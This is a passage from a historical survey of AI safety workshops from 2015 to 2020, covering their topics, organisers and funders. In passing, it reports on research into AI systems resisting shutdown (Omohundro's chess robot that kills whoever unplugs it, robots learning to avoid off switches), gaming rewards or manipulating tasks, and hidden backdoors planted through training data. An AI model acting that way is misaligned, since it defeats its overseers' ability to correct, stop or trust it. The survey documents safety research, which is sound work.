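Abel, who also took notes at AAAI two months later, left NIPS with the impression that safety research was "starting to mix with the broader machine learning community".

### What followed, 2018 to 2020

The workshop had no direct successor at ICML or NeurIPS the following year.

| Meeting | Workshop on AI safety or alignment | Workshops on neighbouring subjects |
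|---|---|---|
| ICML 2018 | none listed | Goal Specifications for Reinforcement Learning; deep learning for safety-critical engineering |
| NeurIPS 2018 | none | Security in Machine Learning; Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI |
| ICML 2019 | none | Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning; Security and Privacy of Machine Learning |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Safety and Robustness in Decision-making | Machine Learning with Guarantees |
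| ICML 2020 | unclear | unclear |
| NeurIPS 2020 | unclear | Cooperative AI; Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research; Resistance AI |

The ICML 2018 entry is less certain than the two below it. ICML met jointly with IJCAI in Stockholm that year, and the list in ICML (2018) omits four workshops on fairness and interpretability that appear in IJCAI (2018), so it could have other gaps.

The people who had run the earlier workshops were still organising workshops, but on narrower subjects. NeurIPS's *NIPS 2018 Workshop book* (2018) lists Steinhardt as an organiser of the workshop on security, Weller of one on privacy and Dragan of one on intelligent transport. The following summer, according to ICML's *Workshops* (2019), Steinhardt and Liang helped organise a workshop on security and privacy, and Dietterich helped organise one on uncertainty and robustness. Dietterich and his co-organisers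 gave the example of a network trained to read handwritten digits that confidently identifies a picture of a cat as a digit. Goodfellow had warned about the same false confidence, but Dietterich's group discussed it in connection with medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

Robustness, security and monitoring had grown large enough to support their own workshops, but value alignment had not, at least at these two conferences. The closest at ICML in 2019 was a workshop on imitation and intent, whose organisers wanted to help machines infer people's intentions and listed AI safety among the fields they hoped to attract. A list of accepted workshops can't show whether the chairs rejected a workshop on alignment or nobody proposed one. By January 2019 researchers could also submit alignment papers to AAAI's new SafeAI workshop.

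Safety returned to the title of a NeurIPS workshop in December 2019, with a mostly near-term meaning. The call for papers, NeurIPS's *Safety and Robustness in Decision-making* (2019), said that designers must guarantee safe interaction with users and good performance despite noise, changes in the environment and false assumptions. One speaker, an engineer at Ford, discussed how fixed rules could make a self-driving car's learned behaviour safer (NeurIPS, 2019).

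Workshops at the online NeurIPS of 2020 took different approaches to AI's effects on society. *Cooperative AI* called for research on how machines and people could work together, and on the dangers of machines that are good at cooperating, such as collusion and coercion. The organisers of the *Resistance AI Workshop* objected that AI research was concentrating power in governments and companies at the expense of marginalised people. They were less concerned with whether AI systems would do as their owners wished. On this view, even a system perfectly aligned with the wrong people could do harm.

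The other workshop, *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020), responded to new rules requiring NeurIPS authors to describe the wider effects of their work. Its organisers included Solon Barocas, from the fairness workshops, and Stuart Russell, so it brought together researchers on fairness and on long-term safety, two groups that had started out separately at these conferences.

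### Safe Machine Learning at ICLR

The Safe Machine Learning workshop, held outside the four conferences, deliberately combined near-term and long-term safety. It took place in New Orleans on 6 May 2019 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine learning conference. Krakovna, one of the organisers, writes in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) that one of their main goals was to bring together the two research communities.

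They divided the subject into three parts, which ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* defines:

- Specification is defining the purpose of a system. It includes reward hacking, harmful side effects and fairness.
- Robustness is designing the system to withstand disturbances, such as unfamiliar or hostile inputs.
- Assurance is monitoring, understanding and controlling what the system does. It includes interpretability, privacy and being able to interrupt a machine safely.

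This scheme grouped each long-term problem with a near-term one. A hiring program that has learned old prejudices from its data and a robot that gets its reward without doing the intended task are both failures of specification, because their objectives differ from what people wanted.

Krueger presented one of the long-term papers, on hidden incentives for machines to change the task they face. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could make the prediction much easier by waking the owner early every morning. Krueger and colleagues produced this kind of behaviour in experiments and showed how to avoid it. In another long-term paper, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments require AI developers to buy regulation from private regulators, which the governments would oversee.

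In the talk on assurance, Cynthia Rudin argued that a program can be interpretable without becoming less accurate. The NIPS panel in 2015 had been divided on this question. Goodfellow also spoke again, and he still urged researchers to look beyond small changes to an input.

The first of two panels, on overlaps, concluded that better interpretability would help with every safety problem. It also discussed an idea close to Goodfellow's, that a system which games its reward has found an adversarial example for its reward function. But someone warned that similar problems may need different solutions, because a method that works on today's systems might not be general enough to help with value alignment. The second panel, on priorities, called for more realistic tests. One suggestion was to have a program build something new in the video game Minecraft without touching what was already there,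 to test whether it could avoid side effects nobody had listed. The panellists also asked for more help from social scientists in defining fairness, and for better cybersecurity.

### Did the wording help?

The organisers never explained in their calls why they chose the word "reliable". The closest thing to an explanation comes from CSER, one of the Barcelona workshop's sponsors, whose *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* describes these workshops as a way to "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish. It is reasonable to infer, given the scepticism at the NIPS symposium, that the organisers picked a modest name to attract people who would have avoided a workshop on superintelligence.

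Some of those people did take an interest. Sébastien Destercke, a French computer scientist, forwarded the 2017 call to a mailing list for researchers on imprecise probability and recommended it "in particular" for its robustness topics, which had nothing to do with human values. The organisers might have hoped for this kind of response. But Goodfellow was an invited speaker at a workshop with "aligned" in its title, so by the end of 2017 the word was not putting off everyone in the mainstream. A student deciding where to send a first paper might have been more cautious than an invited speaker.

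A broad subject also meant that a workshop could fill up with robustness research that did little for alignment. The best evidence is Krakovna's report on the ICLR workshop. Half of the near-term submissions were about adversarial examples, which skewed the papers the organisers accepted, and only five of the 35 were about long-term safety or value alignment. Many papers on adversarial examples in these years dealt with small changes to images, which Goodfellow had said were not the real problem.

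The ICLR organisers had put "safe" in their title and named value alignment in their description, so the word "reliable" can't explain the small share of long-term papers. The breadth of the call and the popularity of adversarial examples are more likely causes. Krakovna doesn't say that near-term papers displaced good long-term ones. Few people were working on long-term safety in 2019, so a narrower call would have raised the share of long-term papers but probably not their number.

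## How did IJCAI and AAAI come to hold yearly AI safety workshops?

AAAI and IJCAI began hosting yearly AI safety workshops in 2019, when the same group of mostly European researchers started one at each conference. Some of the group came from safety engineering, which aims to keep aircraft, cars and industrial plants from harming people, and they wanted its methods discussed alongside value alignment. IJCAI's 2016 workshop on the dangers of AI had drawn on philosophers and lawyers for expertise.

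### Ethics for Artificial Intelligence, 2016

The 2016 workshop took place in New York on 9 July, just before the main conference. Its organisers were the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge and three philosophers, Peter Millican, Christopher Megone and Paula Boddington. In the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, they complained that people had been debating topics from military drones to superintelligence in "a scientific vacuum", without hearing from those who build AI. FLI gave money for bursaries.

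Most of the morning was about technology that existed or soon would. According to the University of Oxford's *Abstracts, Ethics for AI Workshop, IJCAI-16, New York*, Michael Wellman and Uday Rajan used automated share trading as a test case for regulating machines that act on their own. Ugo Pagallo recommended special zones, based on a Japanese model, where looser rules would help lawmakers learn what laws robots need.

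All five afternoon talks were about how to think about more advanced machines. Toby Walsh repeated his case against the singularity from AAAI's workshop that February. Nate Soares of MIRI discussed how a machine might learn what to value from labelled examples, since even a machine that understood its designers' intentions might not act on them. Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy considered people who would deliberately build a malevolent AI.

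Wolfhart Totschnig argued that Bostrom and others had mistaken a political problem for a technical one. He thought that trying to control a superintelligence might cause the catastrophe people feared, and that they should instead look for a way to live with it peacefully, with each side vulnerable to the other. This would work only if people could harm the superintelligence, and Bostrom worried that they might soon be unable to.

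Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio had opened the afternoon by holding AI researchers partly responsible for the public's fears. *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017), the full version of their talk, traces those fears to two mistakes. One concerns the word "autonomous". Engineers call a machine autonomous if it selects its actions while running, based on its inputs and without human intervention. By this definition, a garden sprinkler that responds to soil moisture is more autonomous than one on a timer. Other people associate the word with free will, so they imagine a machine with interests of its own.

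Johnson and Verdicchio accept that such machines are hard to predict, but they attribute this to what users don't know, such as the inputs a machine has received. A machine's program and parts still limit what it can do. People can predict that a robot vacuum cleaner won't fly, for example, even though they can't predict its exact path across a room.

The other mistake, which Johnson and Verdicchio call sociotechnical blindness, is to forget the people who design a machine, pay for it and decide where to use it. They illustrate it with a chess robot imagined by Stephen Omohundro, whose arguments about shutdown MIRI had cited in *Corrigibility*. The robot kills a person who tries to unplug it, because nothing in its chess-playing goal counts against murder. They reply that the robot couldn't shoot anyone unless somebody had given it a gun and the software to fire it, and that whoever did so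 would be responsible.

This answer is good for a robot with one arm and a chessboard, but weaker for software. Omohundro's robot also breaks into other computers, which a program with an internet connection could do without any new parts. Johnson and Verdicchio also acknowledge that a machine might acquire the instruction to pull a trigger through machine learning, without anyone having chosen it.

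Another of their examples, a robot dog imagined by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, raises the same difficulty. The dog discovers that it can save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a small child. Johnson and Verdicchio say its designers should have also given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. No doubt they should have, but value alignment researchers were worried that designers would leave out such goals. The argument is more convincing about who is to blame for what a machine does than about whether anyone can control it.

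Johnson and Verdicchio thought the open letter on autonomous weapons made much more sense than warnings about uncontrollable AI, because the letter was about what people might do with machines. On that view, Pistono and Yampolskiy's talk on malicious designers was closer to the real issue than Soares's.

### IJCAI's other years

In 2015, IJCAI had taken up these subjects outside its workshops. The weapons letter was announced at its meeting in Buenos Aires, which also had a panel called "Who speaks for AI?", according to IJCAI. Wooldridge chaired that conference, so the panel's question may have been on his mind when he helped to organise the ethics workshop.

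The ethics workshop doesn't seem to have met again. For 2017, IJCAI accepted a workshop on evaluating general-purpose AI, which bears on how to recognise a machine with human-level abilities. Another covered how people and robots work together. In a mailing-list notice, PlanetKR's *IJCAI 2017 HUMAN-ROBOT ENGAGEMENT*, its organisers included law-abiding robots and the ethics of social robots among ten suggested topics. In 2018, IJCAI listed a first workshop on deep learning in safety-critical engineering, and that year's main proceedings included a survey of AGI safety by Everitt, Lea and Hutter. None of the workshops treated AI safety as a subject in its own right.

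### Safety engineers and value alignment

SafeAI first met at AAAI in Honolulu on 27 January 2019, and AISafety at IJCAI in Macao on 11 and 12 August. Largely the same people ran both, and *SafeAI 2020*, a call for papers on EasyChair, describes AISafety as a "sister" workshop.

From the first call, EasyChair's *SafeAI 2019*, the workshops' suggested topics included standards, certification and experience from the car and health industries, as well as corrigibility, reward hacking and the safety of AGI. In EasyChair's *AISafety 2019*, the organisers explained that they thought the assumptions behind traditional safety engineering no longer held for learning systems that act in the physical world with less and less human control. They also wanted to connect the problems of such systems with those of more capable ones, "up to and including" AGI.

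Under the traditional approach, engineers list the ways a car's brakes could fail, write requirements to prevent each failure, and trace every requirement to a part of the design. They can't do this for a neural network that recognises pedestrians, because nobody has specified what a pedestrian looks like.

Testing is a poor substitute. If a dangerous failure has probability *p* in any hour of driving, the chance of *n* hours without one is

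*(1 − p)ⁿ*

For 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below *p*, engineers need enough trouble-free hours to bring this down to 0.05, which happens when

*n ≈ 3/p*

For a failure rate of one in 10 million hours, that means 30 million hours of driving without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would take nearly three and a half years, and any change to the software could mean starting again. Engineers therefore write assurance cases, structured arguments that combine test results with other evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

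Safety engineers and alignment researchers both worried about machines that meet their specifications and still do harm. Engineers who work on self-driving cars worry a lot that their assumptions about the environment are false. In Honolulu, for instance, Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik spoke about operational design domains, meaning the roads, weather and traffic in which a car is supposed to work. Alignment researchers worry more about faulty requirements, like the robot vacuum cleaner's.

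The organisers came from both sides. Huáscar Espinoza worked at the French atomic energy commission and Mauricio Castillo-Effen at the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. José Hernández-Orallo of Valencia and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a project on how AGI's risks depend on its generality (CSER, *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*). The first call also reached engineers directly when Mario Gleirscher, a visiting researcher in York's group on high-integrity systems, forwarded it to a system safety mailing list (Gleirscher, 2018, *AAAI-19 Workshop on AI Safety (SafeAI 2019)*).

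The table groups the sessions of the first four workshops by their main subject. The grouping is approximate, since some sessions mixed several.

| Workshop | Safety engineering | Value alignment and advanced AI | Other sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI 2019 | planning and operation; automated driving; requirements and characteristics | new paradigms in AI and AGI safety | adversarial machine learning |
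| AISafety 2019 | autonomous vehicles | reinforcement learning safety; value alignment, ethics and bias | safe learning |
| SafeAI 2020 | assurance cases; uncertainty | none | adversarial machine learning; AI Safety Landscape; fairness and bias |
| AISafety 2020 | testing and monitoring | safe and value-aligned learning | adversarial machine learning; AI Safety Landscape |

### Honolulu and Macao, 2019

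The opening session in Honolulu mixed the two subjects. dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* (2019) lists a paper on planning robots' movements around people, followed by one from Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison on interrupting a robot safely. To keep a robot from learning to avoid its off switch, they proposed moving it into a simulation whenever someone stops it. The robot could keep earning reward there without detecting the change. The scheme would presumably fail with a robot that could tell the simulation from the real world.

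The invited speakers were just as varied. CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) lists talks by Sandeep Neema of DARPA, the American military research agency, on assured autonomy; Francesca Rossi on "ethically bounded" AI; Ian Goodfellow on adversarial robustness; and Alessio Lomuscio on determining which states a system controlled by a neural network can reach. Peter Eckersley argued that an AGI should not have a utility function. An IBM team won the best paper prize for a method of detecting whether someone had planted a hidden fault in a neural network through its training data, an ordinary computer security problem.

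Value alignment was most prominent in Macao. John McDermid, a safety engineer at York, gave the invited talk, on a framework for assuring the safety of autonomous systems. But the four papers on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) all dealt with problems familiar from the alignment workshops. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019) lists Viktoriya Krakovna and Shane Legg as co-authors of two of them. One of these two proposed penalising a machine for making situations unreachable that it could still have reached by doing nothing. A robot that breaks a vase can never restore the room to how it was, so it is penalised even if its designers never mentioned vases. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli presented a related method, which penalises a machine for changing its ability to achieve other goals.

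The next session was about self-driving cars, with papers on uncertain perception and on spotting safety violations. In each session the speakers gave short pitches and then answered questions together on a panel. The organisers hoped this would produce more debate, but they had mostly grouped similar papers, so few panels probably had car engineers debating people worried about AGI.

### New York and an online Yokohama

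SafeAI's second meeting, held in New York on 7 February 2020, gave more time to safety engineering. Bang and colleagues describe a session on assurance cases with two papers. One covered the ways a learned component can contribute to a hazard. In the other, a York group offered reusable patterns for arguing that such a component is safe. Colin Paterson presented the York paper, according to the University of York's *SafeAI 2020 AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*. François Terrier, of the same French commission as Espinoza, spoke on qualifying AI systems for use as they change. Ece Kamar of Microsoft discussed how to find an AI system's blind spots, and Sameer Singh discussed how to test programs that process language.

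No session was about value alignment, and the papers closest to it in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2020* (2020) were posters. Carroll Wainwright and Eckersley presented SafeLife, a set of simulated environments for testing whether learning programs cause unwanted side effects. Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey asked when honesty is the winning strategy in AI debate. Debate is a proposed way to supervise very capable machines, in which two of them argue and a person picks the winner.

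In the opening remarks of *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) told the audience that with so many perspectives in the room, somebody could probably criticise any of the day's papers harshly for missing an important issue. They asked for constructive criticism and said the field had to be "voraciously interdisciplinary" to be of any use.

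The pandemic disrupted plans for the second AISafety workshop. EasyChair's *AISafety 2020* announced it for Yokohama on 11 and 12 July 2020, but IJCAI postponed the whole conference to January 2021, and dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2020* (2020) lists the workshop as an online event. The organisers still published the papers on schedule. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2020* appeared on 16 July, about six months before the January meeting date given on its title page (Espinoza, McDermid and colleagues, 2020).

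Value alignment had a session again. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan examined what happens when a robot learns people's wishes from their choices but is wrong about what they could have chosen. If someone eats an apple because there are no oranges left, a robot that thinks oranges were available will conclude that the person prefers apples. Carey had made a similar objection to the off-switch game. In another paper, Freedman asked how a program that matches kidney donors with patients should reflect the views of people who disagree.

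Both series continued online in 2021. SafeAI opened that February with a keynote by engineers from Airbus and Thales on standards for AI in aviation.

### The AI Safety Landscape

The organisers also wanted engineers and AI researchers to agree on a map of their field, which they called the AI Safety Landscape. In their slides *AI Safety Landscape*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues explained that the field needed more agreement about what its terms meant and which problems it covered. They hoped to produce a series of reports and eventually a body of knowledge, an agreed account of what people in a profession should know.

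For example, York's safety engineers used "assurance" to mean the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system, while in DeepMind's scheme, which the ICLR workshop had adopted, it also covered the means of controlling a system. The organisers named both groups' schemes among the related efforts they wanted to bring together. The third was the Future of Life Institute's own *FLI AI Safety Research Landscape*, an interactive chart of technical research and how its parts fit together.

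The first meeting took up the second day of the Macao workshop, on 12 August 2019. Invited speakers were to introduce each part of the map and panels were to discuss it, to reach preliminary agreement on the field's scope and main categories. McDermid was among the speakers, according to the University of York's *AI Safety 2019*.

The second took place at Bloomberg's offices in New York on 6 February 2020, the day before SafeAI. Participants favoured an online, interactive knowledge base, which they thought might lead to formal standards. They expected it to serve researchers, engineers and regulators, and perhaps journalists and the general public, but had not yet worked out what each group would get from it or whether it should be a wiki.

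They also asked, "Should we add AGI to the landscape?" Espinoza and colleagues recorded reasons on each side:

- For including it, many of AGI's safety problems have counterparts in existing systems. Their examples are value alignment and explainability, or being able to say why a system did what it did.
- Against, AGI was still hypothetical. Some of its problems differ from those of existing systems and won't appear until much more powerful ones exist, so engineers and regulators might have little use for them in the near term.

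The argument against including AGI is that some readers would have no use for it, but the participants already had an answer. They wanted the map to offer different "lenses" to different people, so an engineer certifying a car would not have had to see the part on AGI. A more serious obstacle was that the organisers wanted to concentrate on generally accepted knowledge. Researchers had accepted very little about AGI, as the disagreements between Walsh and Yampolskiy, or Carey and the Berkeley group, show. The argument for including AGI applies only to problems with present-day counterparts. A machine's incentive to resist shutdown had almost none in 2020, yet it was one of the problems that most worried people at MIRI.

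The slides don't record a decision, but at least one of the organisers evidently wanted the project to cover AGI. That summer Hernández-Orallo presented a two-page paper on the project, subtitled "From short-term specific system engineering to long-term artificial general intelligence", at a conference on dependable computer systems (Hernández-Orallo, 2020, *AI Safety Landscape*).

The main categories were also unsettled. Participants in New York pointed out that the draft had no category for policy and governance, asked whether ethics should be separate, and suggested adding interactions between machines. They thought the social sciences should have an important role, for example in explaining how people come to trust a system. Some of these changes would have extended the map well beyond engineering.

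People from more than a dozen organisations offered to help. The organisers promised to specify the map's form, its revised categories and who would maintain it within a couple of months. They planned to meet again at IJCAI in Japan, but the conference's postponement delayed that meeting by half a year. The Landscape session in the 2020 proceedings has only one paper, in which McDermid and Yan Jia proposed a "collaborative model" of AI safety.

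The project probably continued under another name. *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021), an entry in an online directory of standards bodies, describes an active group developing an online, interactive knowledge base by consensus. The planned contents include terminology, research gaps and connections with other disciplines. The entry doesn't mention the workshops, but the group's aims are nearly identical to the project's. The knowledge base was still being developed in October 2021, more than two years after Macao.

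## Who organised and paid for the events?

At least 45 people organised the 15 events in the table below, which fall into three groups. Researchers interested in AI ethics ran the early AAAI workshops and their successor, AIES. Machine learning researchers ran the events at ICML and NIPS. Safety engineers ran SafeAI and AISafety with colleagues from Cambridge and FLI. Only one person, Richard Mallah of FLI, helped to organise events in more than one group. Organisations worried about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, helped pay for events in all three groups.

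### The organisers

| Group | Event | Organisers |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | AAAI workshop, 2015 | Walsh |
| AI ethics | AAAI workshop, 2016 | Bonet, Koenig, Kuipers, Mallah, Nourbakhsh, Russell, Vardi, Walsh |
| AI ethics | IJCAI workshop, 2016 | Boddington, Megone, Millican, Wooldridge |
| AI ethics | AAAI workshop, 2017 | Boddington, Brundage, Bryson, Goldsmith, Kuipers, Walsh |
| AI ethics | AIES, 2018 | Furman, Marchant, Price, Rossi |
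| AI ethics | AIES, 2019 | Conitzer, Gillian Hadfield, McAfee, Vallor |
| Machine learning | NIPS symposium, 2015 | Osborne, Shanahan, Weller |
| Machine learning | Reliable Machine Learning, ICML 2016 | Critch, Dietterich, Liang, Steinhardt, Taylor, Weller |
| Machine learning | Reliable Machine Learning, NIPS 2016 | Duvenaud, Hadfield-Menell, Liang, Steinhardt, Weller |
| Machine learning | Reliable Machine Learning, ICML 2017 | Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Steinhardt, Weller |
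| Machine learning | Aligned AI, NIPS 2017 | Dragan, Duvenaud, Hadfield-Menell, Krueger, Steinhardt |
| Safety engineering | SafeAI, AAAI 2019 | Castillo-Effen, Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo, Huang, Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| Safety engineering | AISafety, IJCAI 2019 | Chen, Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo, Huang, Lecue, Mallah, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yu |
| Safety engineering | SafeAI, AAAI 2020 | Castillo-Effen, Chen, Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo, Huang, Mallah, McDermid, Ó hÉigeartaigh |
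| Safety engineering | AISafety, IJCAI 2020 | Castillo-Effen, Chen, Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo, Huang, Mallah, McDermid, Ó hÉigeartaigh |

The table leaves out AIES's 2020 meeting and the workshops on neighbouring subjects at ICML and NeurIPS after 2017.

Official sources credit organisers differently. *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics, Papers from the 2015 AAAI Workshop* (Walsh, 2015) names only its editor, so other people may have helped organise the workshop in Austin. For 2016, the table combines the seven editors of *AI, Ethics, and Society, Papers from the 2016 AAAI Workshop* (Bonet, Koenig and colleagues, 2016) with Mallah, whom *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program* (Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues, 2016) lists on the organising committee. For 2017, *Reports of the Workshops of the 31st AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Anderson, Barták and colleagues, 2017) credits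 only Walsh, but AAAI's page for the workshop lists a committee of six.

The table lists the programme chairs for AIES, who in AIES (2019) included the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the philosopher Shannon Vallor. For the two safety workshops of 2019, it lists the editors of *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019) and *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019).

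Sixteen of the 45 people organised more than one event.

| Number of events | People |
|---|---|
| 4 | Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo, Huang, Mallah, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Steinhardt, Weller |
| 3 | Castillo-Effen, Chen, Hadfield-Menell, Walsh |
| 2 | Boddington, Duvenaud, Kuipers, Liang, McDermid |

The safety engineers rank high partly because they ran two series with nearly the same committee. Francesca Rossi appears only once in the main table, but she also sat on the AIES steering committee, so she probably had more influence on AIES than her count reflects.

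The ethics group changed its committee every year, but its members also worked together outside the workshops. Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, ask whether frightening stories about machines express a fear of the machines or of the people who design them. All six co-authors also helped with the meetings. Goldsmith, Koenig, Kuipers and Walsh are in the table, Nicholas Mattei ran AIES's student programme in 2018, and Emanuelle Burton co-chaired it in 2019.

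Jacob Steinhardt organised all four machine learning workshops, and Adrian Weller organised the NIPS symposium and the first three workshops. People at NIPS already knew some of this group. Michael Osborne, for example, had organised three earlier NIPS workshops, on subjects such as Bayesian optimisation, and in 2014 had been one of the conference's area chairs, who oversee paper reviews (Conn, 2015, *NIPS Symposium 2015*).

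### The people who linked the groups

Mallah was involved in all three groups. Conn thanks him for helping the official organisers set up the NIPS symposium. Two months later, he organised the afternoon of talks by FLI grant recipients at AAAI. From 2019 he was on the committees of the safety workshops, including the committee listed in AISafety's call for 2020.

Other people linked the groups by reviewing papers or speaking. Stuart Russell, one of the editors in 2016, was on the programme committees of IJCAI's ethics workshop, AIES in 2018 and 2019, and SafeAI in 2020. At Berkeley he worked with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Smitha Milli, who all organised machine learning workshops. Rossi reviewed for the IJCAI workshop and SafeAI. Viktoriya Krakovna, who had helped FLI with the NIPS symposium, reviewed for AIES in 2018 and SafeAI in 2020.

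Reviewing papers together is a weaker connection than planning a programme together. SafeAI's 2020 committee had 47 members, including engineers from Renault and Intel, and most of them may never have discussed the workshop with one another. But some people did review papers on both machine ethics and engineering. A few organisers also presented work to another group. Weller and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh each co-wrote a paper for AIES in 2018.

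### The FLI grants

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. In July 2015 FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. The *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) counts more than 40 academic publications and 10 news articles by grant holders in the following 18 months. That is little more than one academic publication per project, although research often takes longer than 18 months to appear. The count also includes any papers that would have been written without a grant.

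At least four grant holders helped to run events. All four are on the Future of Life Institute's provisional schedule for the afternoon at AAAI:

- Russell's project was on value alignment. He edited the papers of the same workshop.
- Vincent Conitzer's was on building ethics into AI. He joined AIES's steering committee for 2018 and was a programme chair in 2019.
- Rossi's was on safety constraints and ethical principles for systems that make decisions on behalf of a group. She was a programme chair of AIES in 2018.
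- Percy Liang's was on "Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness". He helped organise the reliability workshops at ICML and NIPS in 2016.

Liang's case is the most suggestive because the title of his project would almost have suited the ICML workshop, which took place less than a year after FLI awarded the grants. The grant may have encouraged him and his co-organiser Steinhardt, who was also at Stanford, to propose the workshop. But FLI chose people who had applied to do this kind of research, so Liang was presumably already interested. Russell certainly was, since he had written the research agenda with Max Tegmark before FLI chose any projects.

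It is less clear which grant holders spoke in Phoenix. Albrecht and colleagues report about a dozen short talks and, unlike Conn, list Russell and Liang as members of the closing panel. Other grant holders spoke at later events. Paul Christiano, for example, gave a talk at Aligned AI in 2017.

### Who sponsored which event?

The organisers or sponsors of five events named sources of outside money.

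| Event | Sponsors | Known uses |
|---|---|---|
| NIPS symposium, 2015 | FLI, as a co-sponsor | none given |
| IJCAI ethics workshop, 2016 | FLI | bursaries |
| Reliable Machine Learning, NIPS 2016 | Open Philanthropy Project, CSER, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | none given |
| AIES, 2018 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, DeepMind Ethics & Society, FLI, IBM Research AI, PricewaterhouseCoopers, Tulane University | receptions paid for by DeepMind and Tulane |
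| AISafety, IJCAI 2019 | CSER | none given |

None of the announcements includes the amount of funding. The Open Philanthropy Project is a large American grant-maker, and the Leverhulme Centre is a Cambridge research centre that studies the effects of AI.

Workshops probably needed little money. Conferences provided the rooms, and at NIPS the organisers had to find any travel money for speakers themselves. Sponsorship could therefore have affected who attended more than whether a workshop took place. For example, according to the University of Oxford's page for the IJCAI workshop, bursaries from FLI brought people who could not otherwise have come. The page describes the money as "additional funds", which suggests that FLI was already supporting the organisers' research.

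AIES was a separate conference with two receptions and a student programme, so it needed more money. *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society Program Guide* (2018) reports that 65 students applied and 20 received free registration and a travel grant. It doesn't specify which sponsors paid for this. Two sponsors had employees among the organisers. Rossi worked at IBM, and Brent Venable, who chaired the public event, worked at Tulane. The guide lists nobody from FLI or the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative among the programme chairs or on the steering committee.

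Many events may have had no sponsor. Neither Steinhardt's call for papers for the 2016 ICML workshop nor ICML's official listing of it mentions one. The 2017 call, which Steinhardt signed with three others, doesn't mention a sponsor, and neither does Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' description of Aligned AI. It is unclear who, if anyone, sponsored AIES in 2019 or AISafety in 2020.

Some organisations contributed people as well as, or instead of, money. CSER says it co-organised SafeAI in 2019. MIRI supplied two of the organisers at ICML in New York in 2016. That spring it also held a series of talks and workshops at its Berkeley office, with free food and some help with travel and accommodation. According to MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI*, the series began on 27 May and ended the day before ICML, so attendees could have gone straight on to the conference.

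The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also held its own meetings. In December 2017, while NIPS was in Long Beach, FLI ran a separate workshop there on the ethics of value alignment. It opened with a dinner on the evening of the Aligned AI workshop and continued the next day. FLI wanted computer scientists, social scientists, philosophers and lawyers to compile research problems that no single discipline could solve. The workshop did not need approval from the NIPS workshop chairs, so it is evidence of FLI's priorities rather than the conference's.

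### Did existential-risk organisations start the field?

FLI, CSER, MIRI and similar organisations contributed money or organisers to at least ten of the 15 events. They wanted to change what researchers worked on. CSER says that the Barcelona workshop "encouraged leading AI researchers to publish on AI safety". As a sponsor, CSER has a reason to say its money was well spent, but the claim is plausible for the machine learning workshops. The first had two organisers from MIRI and a third who held an FLI grant, and the second had three sponsors.

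The evidence that grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) led to the workshops is weaker for AAAI. The Austin workshop took place in January 2015, about five months before FLI awarded its grants, so the grants can't explain it. The 2017 workshop filled a day with no sessions reserved for FLI's grant holders.

The organisers of the 2016 workshop, Albrecht and colleagues, describe it as a response to an "increasing appetite" for such discussions inside and outside AI research. Anderson and colleagues mention extra sessions in 2017 about a White House initiative on AI and a New York University meeting on AI ethics. By then governments and universities were holding their own discussions, which could have interested AAAI's members in the subject.

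Every workshop also had to be accepted by a conference committee, although sponsors could make a proposal more attractive, for example by paying for well-known speakers. The NIPS symposium is the best example of a conference itself choosing to hold an event. According to Neil Lawrence, the conversation that led to it took place before Musk's donation.

Aligned AI, held in 2017, was the machine learning workshop most openly about value alignment. University researchers organised it, and its official page lists no sponsor. Three of the five organisers had also run the Barcelona workshop, which received money from CSER and the Open Philanthropy Project. That earlier sponsorship may have helped them build an audience they could later attract without it, or they may have been able to attract one without sponsorship all along.

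The two explanations are hardest to separate at SafeAI and AISafety, because people from Cambridge and FLI planned the programme with safety engineers. Espinoza and colleagues told the 2020 audience that they wanted to consider short-term and long-term safety together. The engineers had their own reasons to hold a workshop on self-driving cars and certification, but without Ó hÉigeartaigh, Mallah and José Hernández-Orallo it might well have covered AGI much less.

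## How many people came, and how many papers were there?

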